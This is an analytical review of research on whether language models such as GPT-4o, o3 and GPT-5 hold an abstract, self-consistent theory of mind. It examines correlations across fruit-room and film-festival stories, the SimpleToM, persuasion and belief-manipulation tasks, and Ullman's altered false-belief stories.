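This calculation assumes that each prompt counts as one answer and that a rule misses when it makes no prediction. Both assumptions fit the data, since every percentage corresponds to a whole number of prompts, and the rules that use only beliefs or only desires, which never make a prediction, score zero.

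GPT-4o correctly sent Alex to the late film in all 36 problems that require waiting. Its total was 66 lower at the festival mainly because of the bottom row, where the two films appeal equally and differ only in the wait. There it chose the early film about half the time, as if the wait made no difference. The breakdown supports Muchovej and colleagues' suspicion that the change from effort to time explained the weaker match.

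The 36 correct answers also ease the worry that GPT-4o took the word "should" in the earlier festival prompt as a request for advice. If it read "should" that way, it would have recommended the early film in 28 of these problems, but it never did.

The answers in the middle row are harder to justify. In 11 of 36 problems, GPT-4o had Alex go to a later film that he expected to dislike, although he expected to like at least part of the earlier one. This would be a mistake even if Alex didn't mind waiting.

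### How closely the two sets of answers correspond

Agreement with HumanToM can't show whether GPT-4o's reasoning is abstract, because GPT-4o could have a different theory from the human one. Muchovej and colleagues therefore also compared its answers directly between worlds. For each type of question, they correlated its probabilities in ContainerWorld with those for the corresponding prompts in MovieWorld. A correlation of 1 means the two sets of probabilities rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they have no linear relationship.

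| GPT-4o has to work out | Prompts per world | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| What he will do | 243 | .48 | .41 to .56 |
| What he believes | 54 | .78 | .68 to .85 |
| What he believes and likes | 18 | .39 | .20 to .57 |
| What he likes | 162 | .18 | .09 to .27 |

Muchovej and colleagues expected a model with an abstract theory of mind to show correlations at or near the maximum. They allow that GPT-4o's inferences about beliefs may reflect "some form of an abstract representation" but conclude that, overall, it has no abstract representation of mental states. In their discussion, they go further and cast "serious doubt" on theory of mind in language models generally. The abstract they published in the 2025 conference proceedings is more careful and limits the conclusion to GPT-4o.

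In an earlier, shorter paper, Muchovej and colleagues wrote that GPT-4o showed "no consistency across tasks", which is hard to reconcile with the .78 they later reported for beliefs.

In a later version of the abstract, "domain-general" replaces the word "abstract". The test is the same, but the new term could mislead because Muchovej and colleagues use it for a theory about minds that applies in every social setting, while Sahin and colleagues use it for mechanisms that also handle photographs and Python lists.

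### What a correlation of .48 can show

A correlation well below 1 does not necessarily mean that most answers differ. Consider an invented model, unrelated to GPT-4o's results. It answers all 27 combinations of beliefs and desires correctly in the fruit room, so it picks the basket in the 4 that call for it and the box in the other 23. At the festival it picks the late film in only 1 of those 4 and the early film everywhere else. Its answers correspond in 24 of 27 cases, or 89%. The correlation between them is

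(1 × 23 − 3 × 0) / √(4 × 23 × 1 × 26) ≈ .47.

The first product in the numerator is the number of matching far answers times the number of matching near answers, and the second is the number of mismatches of one kind times the number of the other. The terms under the root are the totals for each answer in each world.

This model gives matching answers to equivalent stories 89% of the time, but it fails most of the problems that distinguish reasoning about minds from always choosing the nearer option. The 89% doesn't reveal this failure, because always choosing the nearer option would also produce 23 of the 24 matches. The correlation is more informative here.

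GPT-4o had almost the same correlation but made the opposite kind of error. It did well where beliefs and desires call for the far option and poorly where they leave the choice open. The correlation alone doesn't distinguish these two patterns of error, although they suggest very different things about what a model understands.

GPT-4o's general tendency to choose the late film also limits how high the correlation can be, since it chose the late film on 133 prompts and the basket on 63. Even if every basket answer had been matched by a late-film answer, the correlation between its choices would have been only .54. The published correlation of .48 uses probabilities instead of choices, so this limit doesn't apply exactly, but the same tendency may well have lowered it.

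Such a tendency may not be a failure of abstraction. Someone can use the same theory in both stories and still think that waiting at a festival is less of a burden than it looks, perhaps because there is plenty else to do there. The theory is that people weigh costs, and it leaves open how much each cost matters. Alternatively, GPT-4o may not have treated the wait as a cost at all. One way to find out would be to change "90 minutes" to "six hours". If GPT-4o then chose the early film more often, it would seem to be giving waits some weight, but not much.

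A high correlation can also hide changes in a model's preferred answer. Suppose a model gives the far option probabilities of .2, .4 and .9 on three fruit problems, and .1, .2 and .45 on their festival counterparts. The correlation is 1, but the model prefers the far option on the third fruit problem and the near option on its festival counterpart. A study of abstractness should therefore report both the correlation and how often the preferred answers match.

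### Why beliefs might carry over better than desires

The high correlation for beliefs may result from models copying their answers from the prompt. In the prompt templates that Muchovej and colleagues published with the earlier version, a question about what John believes comes after a statement of what the box and basket really contain. A model could copy those contents into its answer and do the same with the films at the festival. Its answers would then correspond perfectly without any reasoning about John or Alex.

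Copying is a reasonable strategy because people's beliefs are usually true, but it ignores what the character did. Suppose John likes only oranges, the box holds apples and the basket holds oranges. The copied beliefs explain why he would go to the basket, but if he goes to the box, he probably thinks it holds oranges. The prompts pair every set of tastes and facts with both actions, and the copied beliefs predict only one of them, so they don't fit the action in 27 of the 54 belief prompts. In 9 of these, John likes both fruits and walks to the basket anyway, which no beliefs would explain under HumanToM. A high correlation on the other 18 alone would be much better evidence of an abstract understanding of belief.

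Desire prompts contain no such sentence to copy. They also often contain too little information for a definite answer. If John believes that both containers hold apples and takes one from the box, he might like apples, or he might like only oranges and have settled for the nearer container. By the logic of HumanToM, the 162 desire prompts divide as follows:

- In 36, the action reveals exactly which fruits he likes.
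- In 36, it rules out one of the three possible sets of tastes.
- In 45, it reveals nothing, because he would have chosen the near option whatever he liked.
- In 45, he chooses the far option although no tastes would give him a reason to.

In the last two groups, which make up more than half of the prompts, a model can rely only on general expectations about what people like, and these can reasonably differ between fruit and films. Most people probably like both apples and oranges, but fewer may like both action films and romances. A model with a perfectly abstract theory of mind could therefore give different answers in the two worlds. The correlation of .18 is low enough to suggest a real problem, but the 72 prompts in the first two groups would show it more clearly.

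It seems unlikely that GPT-4o was simply bad at reasoning about desires in general. *CogToM* (Tong, Yue and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models, including a later version of GPT-4o, on 46 kinds of theory-of-mind task. Scores on desire questions were mostly between 80% and 95%. The average was about 95% on questions about a person with several desires, but only about 60% on a task, based on research with toddlers, about whether people can have different tastes. Human annotators could agree on an answer to these multiple-choice questions, whereas many of the desire prompts in ContainerWorld and MovieWorld have no such answer.

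The prompts for the joint questions, which ask about beliefs and desires together, were designed to include a sentence reporting what the character did, but both of the complete joint prompts that Muchovej and colleagues print lack it. This may only be a mistake in the figures. If the sentence was also missing from the prompts GPT-4o received, the model had no action from which to infer the character's beliefs and desires.

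### What the study leaves out

Muchovej and colleagues compare GPT-4o's correlations with a maximum of 1, but the same model can give different answers to the same prompt on different runs. The appropriate maximum is how well its answers correlate with themselves when the test is repeated. In classical measurement theory,

observed correlation ≈ true correlation × √(reliability in one world × reliability in the other),

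where reliability is the correlation between repeated runs. If it were .6 in both worlds, even a perfectly abstract model would be expected to score only about .6, and .48 would look fairly good. If it were .95, the same .48 would look poor. The study reports no repeated runs, so we don't know which applies.

Answers to questions with several parts are probably noisier. An answer about desires gives the character's attitude first to apples and then to oranges. GPT-4o picked each word at random in proportion to its probability, so the first part could vary from run to run, and the probabilities for the second part depend on the first. Action predictions have only one part, so they should be more stable.

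Research outside social reasoning gives some idea of how much results can vary when a test is repeated. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025) checked whether models' outputs changed as they should when the input changed in a known way. It reran 99,099 failed tests nine more times each. Counting the original run, 62% failed in most of the ten runs, but only 28% failed in all ten. Many failures seen in a single run are therefore partly due to chance.

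The existing data could also provide a rough check. GPT-4o should give the same probability in all nine action prompts that share a combination of beliefs and desires, so any differences among those probabilities must come from chance or from facts that should not have affected them.

The lack of a human baseline matters here too, because people might not reach a correlation near 1 either. *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (2026) improves on this by including human players and repeated trials. In its text-based game, players track who has seen what in a room full of containers. Each model played all 26 scenarios ten times, with object names and container assignments varied at random. People played them once, and the researchers used the human results only to confirm that the scenarios were clear and possible to complete.

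Such checks matter because versions meant to be equivalent often aren't equivalent. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) describes about 560,000 tests of three models, using 36 kinds of change to the input. On average, 18% of tests failed. But when the researchers examined 937 failures by hand, only about 62% were real errors by the models. In the others, the change might have altered the text's meaning, for example, or the model might have given a different but acceptable answer.

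Muchovej and colleagues acknowledge that their method overestimates the probability of words split into more than one token, such as "dislikes", which GPT-4o writes as "dis" and "likes". They think this made little difference because it affects all tasks and both worlds. The argument about tasks is weak, since the word matters most for questions about desires, where the correlation was lowest. The argument about worlds is stronger, since the same problem in both probably didn't do much to drive the answers apart. Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026), in *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, use a correction that gives the probability of the whole word, which would remove the doubt.

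Because the study used only one pair of worlds and one model, it also can't show how much of the mismatch is specific to film festivals, or whether newer or differently trained models have the same weakness. The method requires token probabilities, which some companies don't provide, and Muchovej and colleagues mention Anthropic's Claude 3.5 as a model they couldn't test. Researchers could test such models by asking each question many times and counting the answers, which would also provide the missing measure of noise.

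### Newer models and other changes of surface

No one appears to have published a repeat of the comparison between ContainerWorld and MovieWorld on any model from 2025 or 2026. Muchovej and colleagues expected other language models to perform similarly, arguing that such models struggle to recover causal structure from statistical patterns. They also thought that larger future models might develop a theory of mind, or might keep becoming more socially proficient without one. Other studies have changed only the setting or the language of social problems, but most compare average scores rather than individual answers.

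*Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2025) found that setting had a small effect on scores. A model with 70 billion parameters and no extra training scored between 66.6% and 70.5% across themes that included an apartment and Andersen's fairy tales. These similar scores suggest that answers carry over between settings but don't establish it, because the model could be right on different questions in each. If it gets 70% of questions right in each of two settings, the share it gets right in both could be anywhere from 40% to 70%.

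Translating a story is in some ways a cleaner test than changing its setting, because the people, objects and events stay the same. *XToM* (Chan, Yim and colleagues, 2025) presents 900 stories and dialogues from three existing tests in English, Chinese, German, French and Japanese. GPT-4o made the first translations, and human annotators corrected them. *XToM* also replaces English names with labels such as "Person 1" to remove the influence names can have on a model's answers, but it doesn't measure that influence.

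Chan and colleagues asked models about facts stated in the text and about what somebody believes. On the subset of everyday conversations, the models gave consistent and mostly correct answers to the factual questions in all five languages. Their answers about beliefs varied much more. GPT-4o scored 11 percentage points higher in Japanese than in Chinese. DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model, scored 84.3% in Chinese and 75.5% in English. Larger models were more consistent about facts, but not necessarily about beliefs.

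The contrast suggests that the models understood the text in every language but had trouble with the beliefs. Part of the contrast, though, probably arises because the belief questions are harder. A model that gets 95% of factual questions right in each of two languages must get at least 90% of them right in both, while the correctness of a model that gets half the belief questions right can differ between languages on far more of them. A fairer comparison would use factual questions as hard as the belief questions. Some stories may also have lost information in translation. Chan and colleagues describe a conversation about festival culture that models handled less well once it was translated from English.

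Tong and colleagues found much less variation. Most of their 22 models, which ranged from systems released in 2023 to OpenAI's GPT-5.1, had nearly identical average scores in Chinese and English. The two results don't necessarily conflict. Tong and colleagues averaged over thousands of short questions of many kinds, so differences on particular tasks can cancel out. They also don't report how often a model gave the same answer to the same question in both languages. Newer models may also have become more consistent, but we can't tell by comparing the two studies because they use different questions.

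The form of the question can matter even when the story and the language stay the same. Kouwenhoven and colleagues gave 17 open-weight models 192 versions of the false-belief task, built from 12 stories. Half end with a sentence such as "John thinks the wine is in the", and half with one such as "John goes to get the wine from the". The next word should be the same in both, because John will look where he thinks the wine is. The models did better with "thinks" than with "goes to get" when the character hadn't seen the object being moved, but worse when the character had.

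Kouwenhoven and colleagues suggest that the word "thinks" itself points towards a mistaken belief. Speakers who know something is true tend to say that John "knows" it, so "thinks" often appears where a belief is doubtful or false. People show a similar effect, so it doesn't prove that the models can't reason about beliefs. But it means a model can answer differently about the same character in the same story, depending on whether the question is about his belief or his action.

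## Do a model's predictions of action agree with its inferences about minds?

GPT-4o's answers in the fruit room poorly predicted most of its answers at the film festival, but it could still have a separate, sound theory for each setting. Muchovej and colleagues tested this in their third study. If GPT-4o had such theories, its action predictions and mental-state inferences should agree within each setting.

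A model with many narrow but sound theories would be reliable in familiar settings but might not be in new ones. Without even those theories, it could contradict itself about the same person in the same situation.

### Deriving inferences from predictions

To test for agreement, we need to know which inferences a model's predictions imply. Bayes' rule provides them. If a character has beliefs *b* and desires *d*, the facts are *s*, and he takes action *a*, then

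P(*d* | *a*, *b*, *s*) ∝ P(*a* | *b*, *d*, *s*) × P(*d*).

The first term on the right is the model's own prediction of his action. The second is the prior, meaning how likely the desires were before he acted.

The table below uses an invented model and the case where Jason believes that the box holds apples and the basket holds oranges. The second column shows the probability the model assigns to Jason crossing the room to the basket, given each set of tastes. If all three sets are equally likely beforehand, these predictions imply the probabilities in the last two columns.

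| Jason likes | Predicted chance of basket | Implied probability if he goes to the basket | Implied probability if he goes to the box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only oranges | .80 | .67 | .11 |
| Only apples | .10 | .08 | .50 |
| Both | .30 | .25 | .39 |

The .67, for example, is .80 / (.80 + .10 + .30). If Jason goes to the basket, the model should therefore give a probability of .67 + .25 = .92 that he likes oranges, and .08 + .25 = .33 that he likes apples. We can then ask the model how likely Jason is to like each fruit. Answers of .9 for oranges and .3 for apples would be consistent with its predictions, but .9 for both would not.

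The predictions don't have to be sensible, as long as the inferences follow from them.

The same method works for beliefs, and for beliefs and desires together. *Who Knows What* (2026) points out that observed behaviour can constrain several mental states jointly. If Jason crosses the room and we know neither his tastes nor his beliefs, we can't tell whether he likes oranges or apples, but we can infer that he probably expects to find something he likes in the basket and not in the box.

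### The strict measure

Muchovej and colleagues first calculated the inferences that GPT-4o's predictions implied, and then correlated them with the inferences it gave when asked directly. They expected a consistent model to score at or near 1. An earlier version of their paper gives these correlations for MovieWorld:

| GPT-4o has to infer | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| What he likes | .57 | .49 to .63 |
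| What he believes | .03 | −.05 to .12 |
| What he believes and likes | .13 | .03 to .12 |

The last row contains an error, since the estimate falls outside the printed interval. For ContainerWorld, the paper reports no positive correlations and shows the results only in a chart, with a scale labeled from −.3 to .1.

Muchovej and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o's action predictions are "unrelated" to its mental-state inferences. That is too strong for desires at the festival, where the correlation is a moderate .57, an exception they mention in an appendix. But the results also give little support to the idea that GPT-4o has a sound theory for each setting. Such a theory should have produced high correlations for all three kinds of inference in both settings.

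Desires and beliefs are in the reverse order from the comparison between worlds. GPT-4o's belief inferences carried over best from fruit to films, but at the festival they were almost unrelated to its action predictions. The model may have copied its belief inferences from the facts stated in the prompt, which would explain both results. Such a model would score exactly 0 on the strict measure, provided that its action predictions correctly ignored those facts. Its belief inferences would depend only on the facts, while the inferences implied by its action predictions would depend only on what the character likes and does. These would be uncorrelated because the prompts combine every set of facts with every set of tastes and both actions.

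However, a sensible observer would also score well below 1. The formulas in the earlier paper use a prior that doesn't vary with the mental state being inferred, so they treat every belief as equally likely before the character acts, but people's beliefs are usually true. Suppose an observer predicts actions with HumanToM, the human-like rule, and assumes that Jason is right about the containers unless his choice shows otherwise. By a rough calculation, this observer's belief inferences would correlate at only about .5 with the ones the formula implies. So a score of .5 would not have been a failure, although .03 is still far below it.

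The prior matters for desires too. Suppose the invented model's prior is that 60% of people like both fruits, 20% only apples and 20% only oranges. After Jason goes to the basket, it should give a probability of .56 that he likes apples, compared with .33 under equal priors. A model could follow Bayes' rule exactly and still appear inconsistent if the researchers assumed a different prior. They could avoid this by asking the model how likely each preference is before telling it what Jason did.

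Actions that make no sense create another difficulty. If Jason believes that both containers hold apples, he has no reason to walk to the basket, whatever he likes. A good model might give this a probability of .002 if he likes only apples, .001 if he likes only oranges and .0001 if he likes both. Bayes' rule turns these numbers into probabilities of .65, .32 and .03. The model's predictions then appear to imply that Jason probably likes only apples, though the differences between them may be noise.

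### The lenient measure

GPT-4o might relate mental states to actions without following Bayes' rule, so Muchovej and colleagues also used a more lenient test. They put the mental state that GPT-4o inferred back into the action-prediction task and checked whether GPT-4o would predict the action it had been asked to explain. Several inferences can pass. If Jason goes to the box, for instance, GPT-4o can infer either that he likes apples or that he likes both fruits, as long as it would predict from that inference that he goes to the box.

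GPT-4o passed far more often on this test. In MovieWorld it scored 83.5% for desires, 81.1% for beliefs and 88.9% for both together. In ContainerWorld, its inferences and predictions agreed "more often than not", though again there are no figures beyond a chart. The published version says only that GPT-4o "fails to reach ceiling" in both worlds and treats this as further evidence of inconsistency.

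But the ceiling may be lower than 100%, because some prompts describe a choice that no mental state can explain under HumanToM. For desires, 45 of the 162 prompts do this. They come from five of the nine combinations of beliefs: the three in which he thinks the box holds both fruits, and the two in which he thinks both containers hold the same single fruit. For beliefs, 9 of the 54 prompts do this, and in all of them he likes both fruits but walks to the basket.

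If all prompts count, a model that followed HumanToM perfectly would score 117/162 for desires and 45/54 for beliefs. When both beliefs and desires are unknown, some combination of the two always explains the action, so a perfect score is possible.

| GPT-4o has to infer | GPT-4o's score in MovieWorld | Perfect score under HumanToM | Score if inferences ignore the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| What he likes | 83.5% | 72.2% | 50% |
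| What he believes | 81.1% | 83.3% | 50% |
| What he believes and likes | 88.9% | 100% | 50% |

GPT-4o's score for desires exceeds the perfect score, which is possible because the measure uses GPT-4o's own predictions instead of HumanToM's. At the festival, GPT-4o predicted the late film in about half of the problems where the two films appealed equally. Many choices of the late film that HumanToM could not explain were therefore consistent with GPT-4o's predictions. The middle column is only a reference point, and GPT-4o's true ceiling was probably higher.

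Neither version of the paper explains how it treats actions that no mental state would produce. The percentages for desires and beliefs don't correspond to whole numbers of prompts out of 162 and 54, so Muchovej and colleagues may have left some prompts out or weighted the answers by probability.

The last column gives the baseline that a score has to beat. A model whose inferences didn't depend on what Jason did would infer the same tastes whether he went to the box or the basket. Those tastes would lead to one predicted action, which would match only one of his two choices. Such a model would therefore score exactly 50% across all the prompts, whatever its predictions were. Excluding the unexplainable prompts would raise this to 69% for desires and 60% for beliefs under HumanToM. GPT-4o scored higher than all of these baselines, so its inferences appear to have depended on Jason's action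 in a way that fitted its own predictions.

This is hard to reconcile with the strict correlation of .03 for beliefs, or with the idea that GPT-4o copied the facts. The observer who assumes that Jason is right until his choice shows otherwise would score 83% on the lenient measure for beliefs, about the same as GPT-4o, but about .5 on the strict one. The discrepancy may arise because the lenient measure was even more lenient than it looks. According to the published version, "only" one of the inferred mental states has to produce the action. If GPT-4o got credit whenever any of several candidate answers worked, a model that ignored the action could score far above 50%, and the high percentages would mean little.

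The answer options may also be incomplete. In the prompts printed in the earlier version, the model can say that a container holds apples or that it holds oranges, but not both. If the actual prompts also lacked that option, GPT-4o could not express a third of the possible beliefs about each container. This wouldn't change the count of unexplainable actions, but it could lower the strict correlation.

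The third study shows that GPT-4o wasn't the ideal Bayesian reasoner that the strict measure assumes. It is much weaker evidence that the model's predictions and inferences were unrelated. A repeat of the study could be more conclusive if it dropped the unexplainable prompts, counted only the model's most likely inference, and reported how a model that ignored the action would score. Systems that calculate their inferences from their own predictions would pass automatically.

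### Inferring a mental state and then using it

Other studies test agreement more simply. They ask a model what somebody knows, and then ask what that person will do because of it.

*SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) is such a test, made up of two-sentence stories. In one, a can of Pringles has mouldy chips in it, and Mary picks it up in a supermarket and walks to the checkout. The model has to say whether Mary is likely to be aware of the mould, whether she will pay for the chips or report the mould, and, if she paid for them, whether that was reasonable. Language models generated 3,600 stories from ten everyday scenarios in which somebody lacks a piece of information, and Gu and colleagues kept the 1,147 that three human annotators all judged valid. The stories avoid words such as "sees" and "thinks", so the model has to work out that Mary can't see through the can.

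Each question has two options, so random guessing would get half right. The first three models below date from 2024, and the others are reasoning models from 2024 and 2025.

| Model | What the character knows | What she will do | Whether it was reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 97.8% | 58.2% | 10.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
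| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |

The 2024 models almost always recognised that Mary didn't know about the mould, but they usually still called her purchase unreasonable. The reasoning models did better, but they were still less accurate at judging the purchase than at inferring what she knew. GPT-5, from August 2025, was the newest model in the comparison, but it did worse than o1-preview on both questions that depend on what Mary knows. GPT-5 is more than a year old, so these scores don't show how large the gap is in current models.

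The near-perfect scores in the first column are less impressive than they look, because the character is unaware in every story and "no" is always the right answer. Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, scored 91.8%, while the larger 3B version scored 62.1%. A general preference for negative answers could produce high scores on the first question and low scores on the third, where the right answer is always that the action was reasonable. Adding stories in which Mary knows about the mould would reveal such a preference. Scores also drop on the question about what she will do, which doesn't have this problem because its options are two actions.

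The word "reasonable" is also ambiguous, like "should" in the festival prompt. Buying mouldy chips is a bad idea given the facts, even if nobody could blame Mary for it. A model that judged the purchase by the facts would give the wrong answer even if it understood Mary's beliefs.

Reminding models of their own answers provides better evidence about what goes wrong. When Gu and colleagues put GPT-4o's answer about Mary's knowledge into the prompt, its score on predicting what she would do rose from 49.5% to 82.8%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rose from 67.0% to 96.9%. These models could evidently predict Mary's action from her ignorance once the prompt drew attention to it. Reminders helped less reliably with judgement, where Claude's score rose to 84.1% but Llama 3.1 405B's rose only to 25.8%.

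Telling GPT-4o to think step by step helped less, raising its score for predicting behaviour to 62.8%. One of its answers suggests why. In that story, Emily has hidden a venomous snake in her toolbox, and a neighbour sees her carrying the toolbox to the community garden. GPT-4o reasoned at length about how dangerous the snake was and predicted that the neighbour would alert animal control, without considering that the neighbour did not know the snake was there.

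This contrasts with GPT-4o's results on the fruit and film stories, where the prompts for predicting actions state the character's beliefs. In those stories, GPT-4o correctly predicted the far option in 70 of the 72 problems that called for it. It seems to have been able to use a belief stated in the prompt, but often failed to supply one that was missing.

The size of the gap also depended on the scenario. Models did almost as well on behaviour as on knowledge when the hidden fact concerned a healthcare product, which Gu and colleagues suggest may be due to safety training on medical topics. Three of the models judged behaviour somewhat more accurately when a container held something unexpected, as in a classic test that psychologists give to children. The ten scenarios are not strictly equivalent in structure, so differences in difficulty could explain some of this variation. But cue matching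 would also produce better results on familiar patterns.

Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, ask whether models lack the ability to use what they infer or have it but fail to apply it. They tested three small open models. Llama 3.1 8B correctly identified what the character knew in 99.4% of the stories but correctly predicted the resulting behaviour in only 28.9%. When it was reminded of its answer about what the character knew, the second figure rose to 63.2%. This suggests that the model's errors come at least partly from failing to apply an ability it has.

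Saxena and colleagues also showed Llama one solved behaviour question from the same type of scenario, with a more ambiguous result. Its score on behaviour rose to 66.0%, but its score on judgement fell from 26.2% to 14.0%. If the example had taught Llama to take the character's ignorance into account, both scores should have risen. Llama may instead have learned that the right answer is the ordinary action, such as paying for the chips.

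Reminding models of characters' mental states does not always help much, even when the reminders are correct. Saxena and colleagues used a second test, DynToM, which has questions about how two characters' beliefs, emotions and intentions change over five scenes. Each question has seven or eight options. When the models were given a table of the correct mental states for every scene, Qwen 2.5 7B improved from 35.7% to 42.2% overall, Llama from 19.7% to 22.0%, and GPT-oss-20B from 13.0% to 14.5%.

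All of these scores depend partly on how researchers collect the answers. When Gu and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B write its answers, it got 54.6% of the judgement questions right. When Saxena and colleagues instead compared the probabilities it assigned to the two options, it got 26.2%. Guessing between two options would score about 50%, so the same model can seem to be guessing under the first method and badly biased under the second.

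### Finding out what someone wants in order to persuade them

In the tests so far, the model only observes. In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) instead made success depend on finding out what someone knows and wants, and then acting on it.

In their game, a persuader tries to get a target to choose one of three policy proposals. Each proposal affects three things, such as AI safety, the speed of AI development and public trust in AI, so there are nine facts in all. The persuader knows all nine, but the target knows only five and starts out preferring a different proposal. To win, the persuader has to reveal two particular facts and withhold two others, so revealing nothing or everything fails.

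In the first experiment, the target was a program that always chose the best proposal given its values and the facts it had. It answered questions about what it knew and wanted, but never volunteered anything. In half of the games the persuader could see the target's knowledge and values, and in the other half it had to ask about them. Someone who revealed *n* facts at random, possibly repeating some, would win with probability

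(7/9)ⁿ × [1 − 2(6/7)ⁿ + (5/7)ⁿ].

The first factor is the chance of revealing neither harmful fact, and the second is the chance of revealing both useful ones. Their product peaks at 7.5% when *n* = 6.

OpenAI's reasoning model o3 won 65% of its games when it could see the target's knowledge and values, but only 6%, no better than chance, when it had to discover them by asking. Human persuaders won 22% and 29% respectively. So o3 was much better than people at working out which facts would change a choice, but only when it was given the target's mental states.

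The model asked about 4.7 questions per game, compared with 6.1 for people. But it revealed 5.3 facts per game, while people revealed 2.5. Two of the nine facts are harmful, so revealing that many usually loses the game.

Moore and colleagues suggest that people use a causal model of the target's mind, while o3 relies on associations between what it can observe and what tends to persuade. They acknowledge that the results could also reflect weak planning over many steps, trouble keeping track of information, or a poor fit with a target that never volunteers anything. Winning 65% of the time requires a persuader to predict how new information will change somebody's choice, which is the main use of a causal model of action. The difficulty therefore seems to lie in gathering the information such a model needs, or in waiting until there is enough.

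In the two other experiments, which used human targets, o3's weakness largely disappeared. When targets played a role with assigned values, o3 won 51% of the games in which those values were hidden from the persuader, compared with 34% for human persuaders. When targets used their own values, the figures were 43% and 37%. These experiments were small, with 18 to 62 games for each combination of persuader and condition.

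But o3 did not win by finding out what people wanted. In the role-playing games with hidden values, it asked only 0.4 questions per game. Moore and colleagues also calculated that, after the same conversations, the program from the first experiment would have chosen the option o3 argued for in 2% of cases. People often volunteered useful information, and sometimes accepted the persuader's choice when it didn't make them worse off. A model can therefore persuade people without inferring much about them, so success at persuasion is poor evidence of a theory of mind.

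### Bringing a belief about

Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, removed conversation from the task. Models had to create a given set of beliefs by moving objects and sending people from room to room. In an example from the instructions for human participants, the goal is for Olivia to be in the cafeteria and believe that the laptop is in the break room when it is actually in reception. The solution is to let her see the laptop in the break room, send her to the cafeteria, and then move the laptop to reception. This reverses the usual false-belief task, because the model has to arrange for the character to be absent when the object is moved.

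This study is useful for testing consistency because each problem has a matching set of questions. A program writes a story in which the same beliefs arise, and the model has to say who believes what. Of the 600 problems, 440 involve a false belief. The four strongest models scored as follows on those 440.

| Model | Answered all the questions | Brought the beliefs about | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
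| GPT-5 | 338 (77%) | 350 (80%) | 276 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 355 (81%) | 209 (48%) | 183 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 356 (81%) | 160 (36%) | 134 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 370 (84%) | 148 (34%) | 132 |

Human participants brought about the beliefs in roughly 55% of these problems, using a click-and-drag version of the task. They didn't answer the questions.

The results for three of the models resemble those from SimpleToM. These models could usually say what people in a story believed, but often couldn't use the same principles to produce those beliefs. GPT-5 was equally good at both, but its success at one only weakly predicted its success at the other. It produced the beliefs in 82% of the problems where it answered the questions correctly, and in 73% of those where it answered them incorrectly. Its equal performance is therefore weak evidence that a single understanding underlies both abilities.

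This doesn't necessarily mean that GPT-5 used two separate theories. A model that acts can choose its own sequence of events, which may be simpler than the one in the program's story. Some mismatches may also be slips, since one wrong move or answer fails the whole problem. Slater and colleagues suggest that training models to act as agents may have made them better at tasks in that format, which would help explain why acting didn't lower GPT-5's score.

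Slater and colleagues also tested abstractness by setting the same 120 combinations of goals in a government building, a hospital, a hotel, a military base and a wedding reception, changing only the people, rooms and objects. The standard deviation of GPT-5's success rate across the five settings was about 5 percentage points, compared with about 1 point for people. Slater and colleagues take this as a sign that the models may rely more on linguistic associations and less on one general ability. The comparison with people is weak, because with 120 attempts per setting, chance alone would normally produce a spread of 3 or 4 points, so the human figure is probably low by luck. Their analysis of all the models together provides stronger evidence. It found that the odds of success were about 27% lower at the wedding reception than in the government building, and about 29% higher in the hotel.

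## When a small change to a story breaks the answer, what has failed?

A model's answer to a story about someone moving a laptop should be the same whether the story is set at a wedding reception or in a government building. Sensitivity tests make small changes that should alter the answer. For example, if Sally watches through a window while Anne moves her marble, Sally no longer has a false belief about where it is.

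The best-known examples date from 2023. The psychologist Michal Kosinski had reported that OpenAI's GPT-3.5 solved false-belief tasks about as well as nine-year-old children. In reply, *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (Ullman, 2023) altered two of Kosinski's stories in four ways each.

### Ullman's eight alterations

In the first story, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". She can't see inside, and she reads the label. Asked to complete a sentence about what she believes is in the bag, GPT-3.5 correctly gave "chocolate" a probability of 99%. In the second story, John puts a cat in a basket and goes to school. Mark moves the cat to a box and goes to work, and then John comes back. GPT-3.5 correctly gave a probability of 98% to John thinking that the cat is in the basket.

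The table shows what happened when Ullman altered the stories.

| Alteration | What the character should believe | GPT-3.5's probability for the original answer |
|---|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | Popcorn | 95% |
| Sam can't read | Nothing definite | 98% |
| A friend has told Sam to ignore the label, and she believes the friend | Popcorn | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | Popcorn | 87% |
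| Both of the cat's containers are transparent | Box | 94% |
| The cat sits on the basket and later on the box, and John looks around | Box | 97% |
| Mark phones John about the move, and John believes him | Box | 97% |
| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | Box | 99% |

GPT-3.5 kept the original answer every time. Ullman concluded that it had probably not learned a theory of mind. He argued that such failures should count for more than a high average score, since a program can get many easy multiplication problems right without having learned to multiply.

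The last alteration seems the most damaging. Mark put the cat in the box himself, so predicting where he will look requires no inference about what anyone can see or has heard. GPT-3.5 was less confident on this question, but it still rated the wrong answer more likely, giving 54% to the basket and 43% to the box.

The altered stories are informative only alongside the originals. A model that ignored beliefs and always reported the true contents or location would get seven of the eight altered stories right, but both originals wrong. In the remaining altered story, Sam can't read, so she has no reason to expect either food and neither answer is right. A fairer version would let the model answer that she doesn't know.

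Ullman used one story for each alteration, and the result from a single story can depend on accidental details of the prompt. In one story, Sam was delighted to find the transparent bag, and the model was asked what she loves eating. GPT-3.5 correctly favored popcorn, by 58% to 36%. An earlier version of the paper reported the opposite, apparently because of an extra space between two sentences in the prompt.

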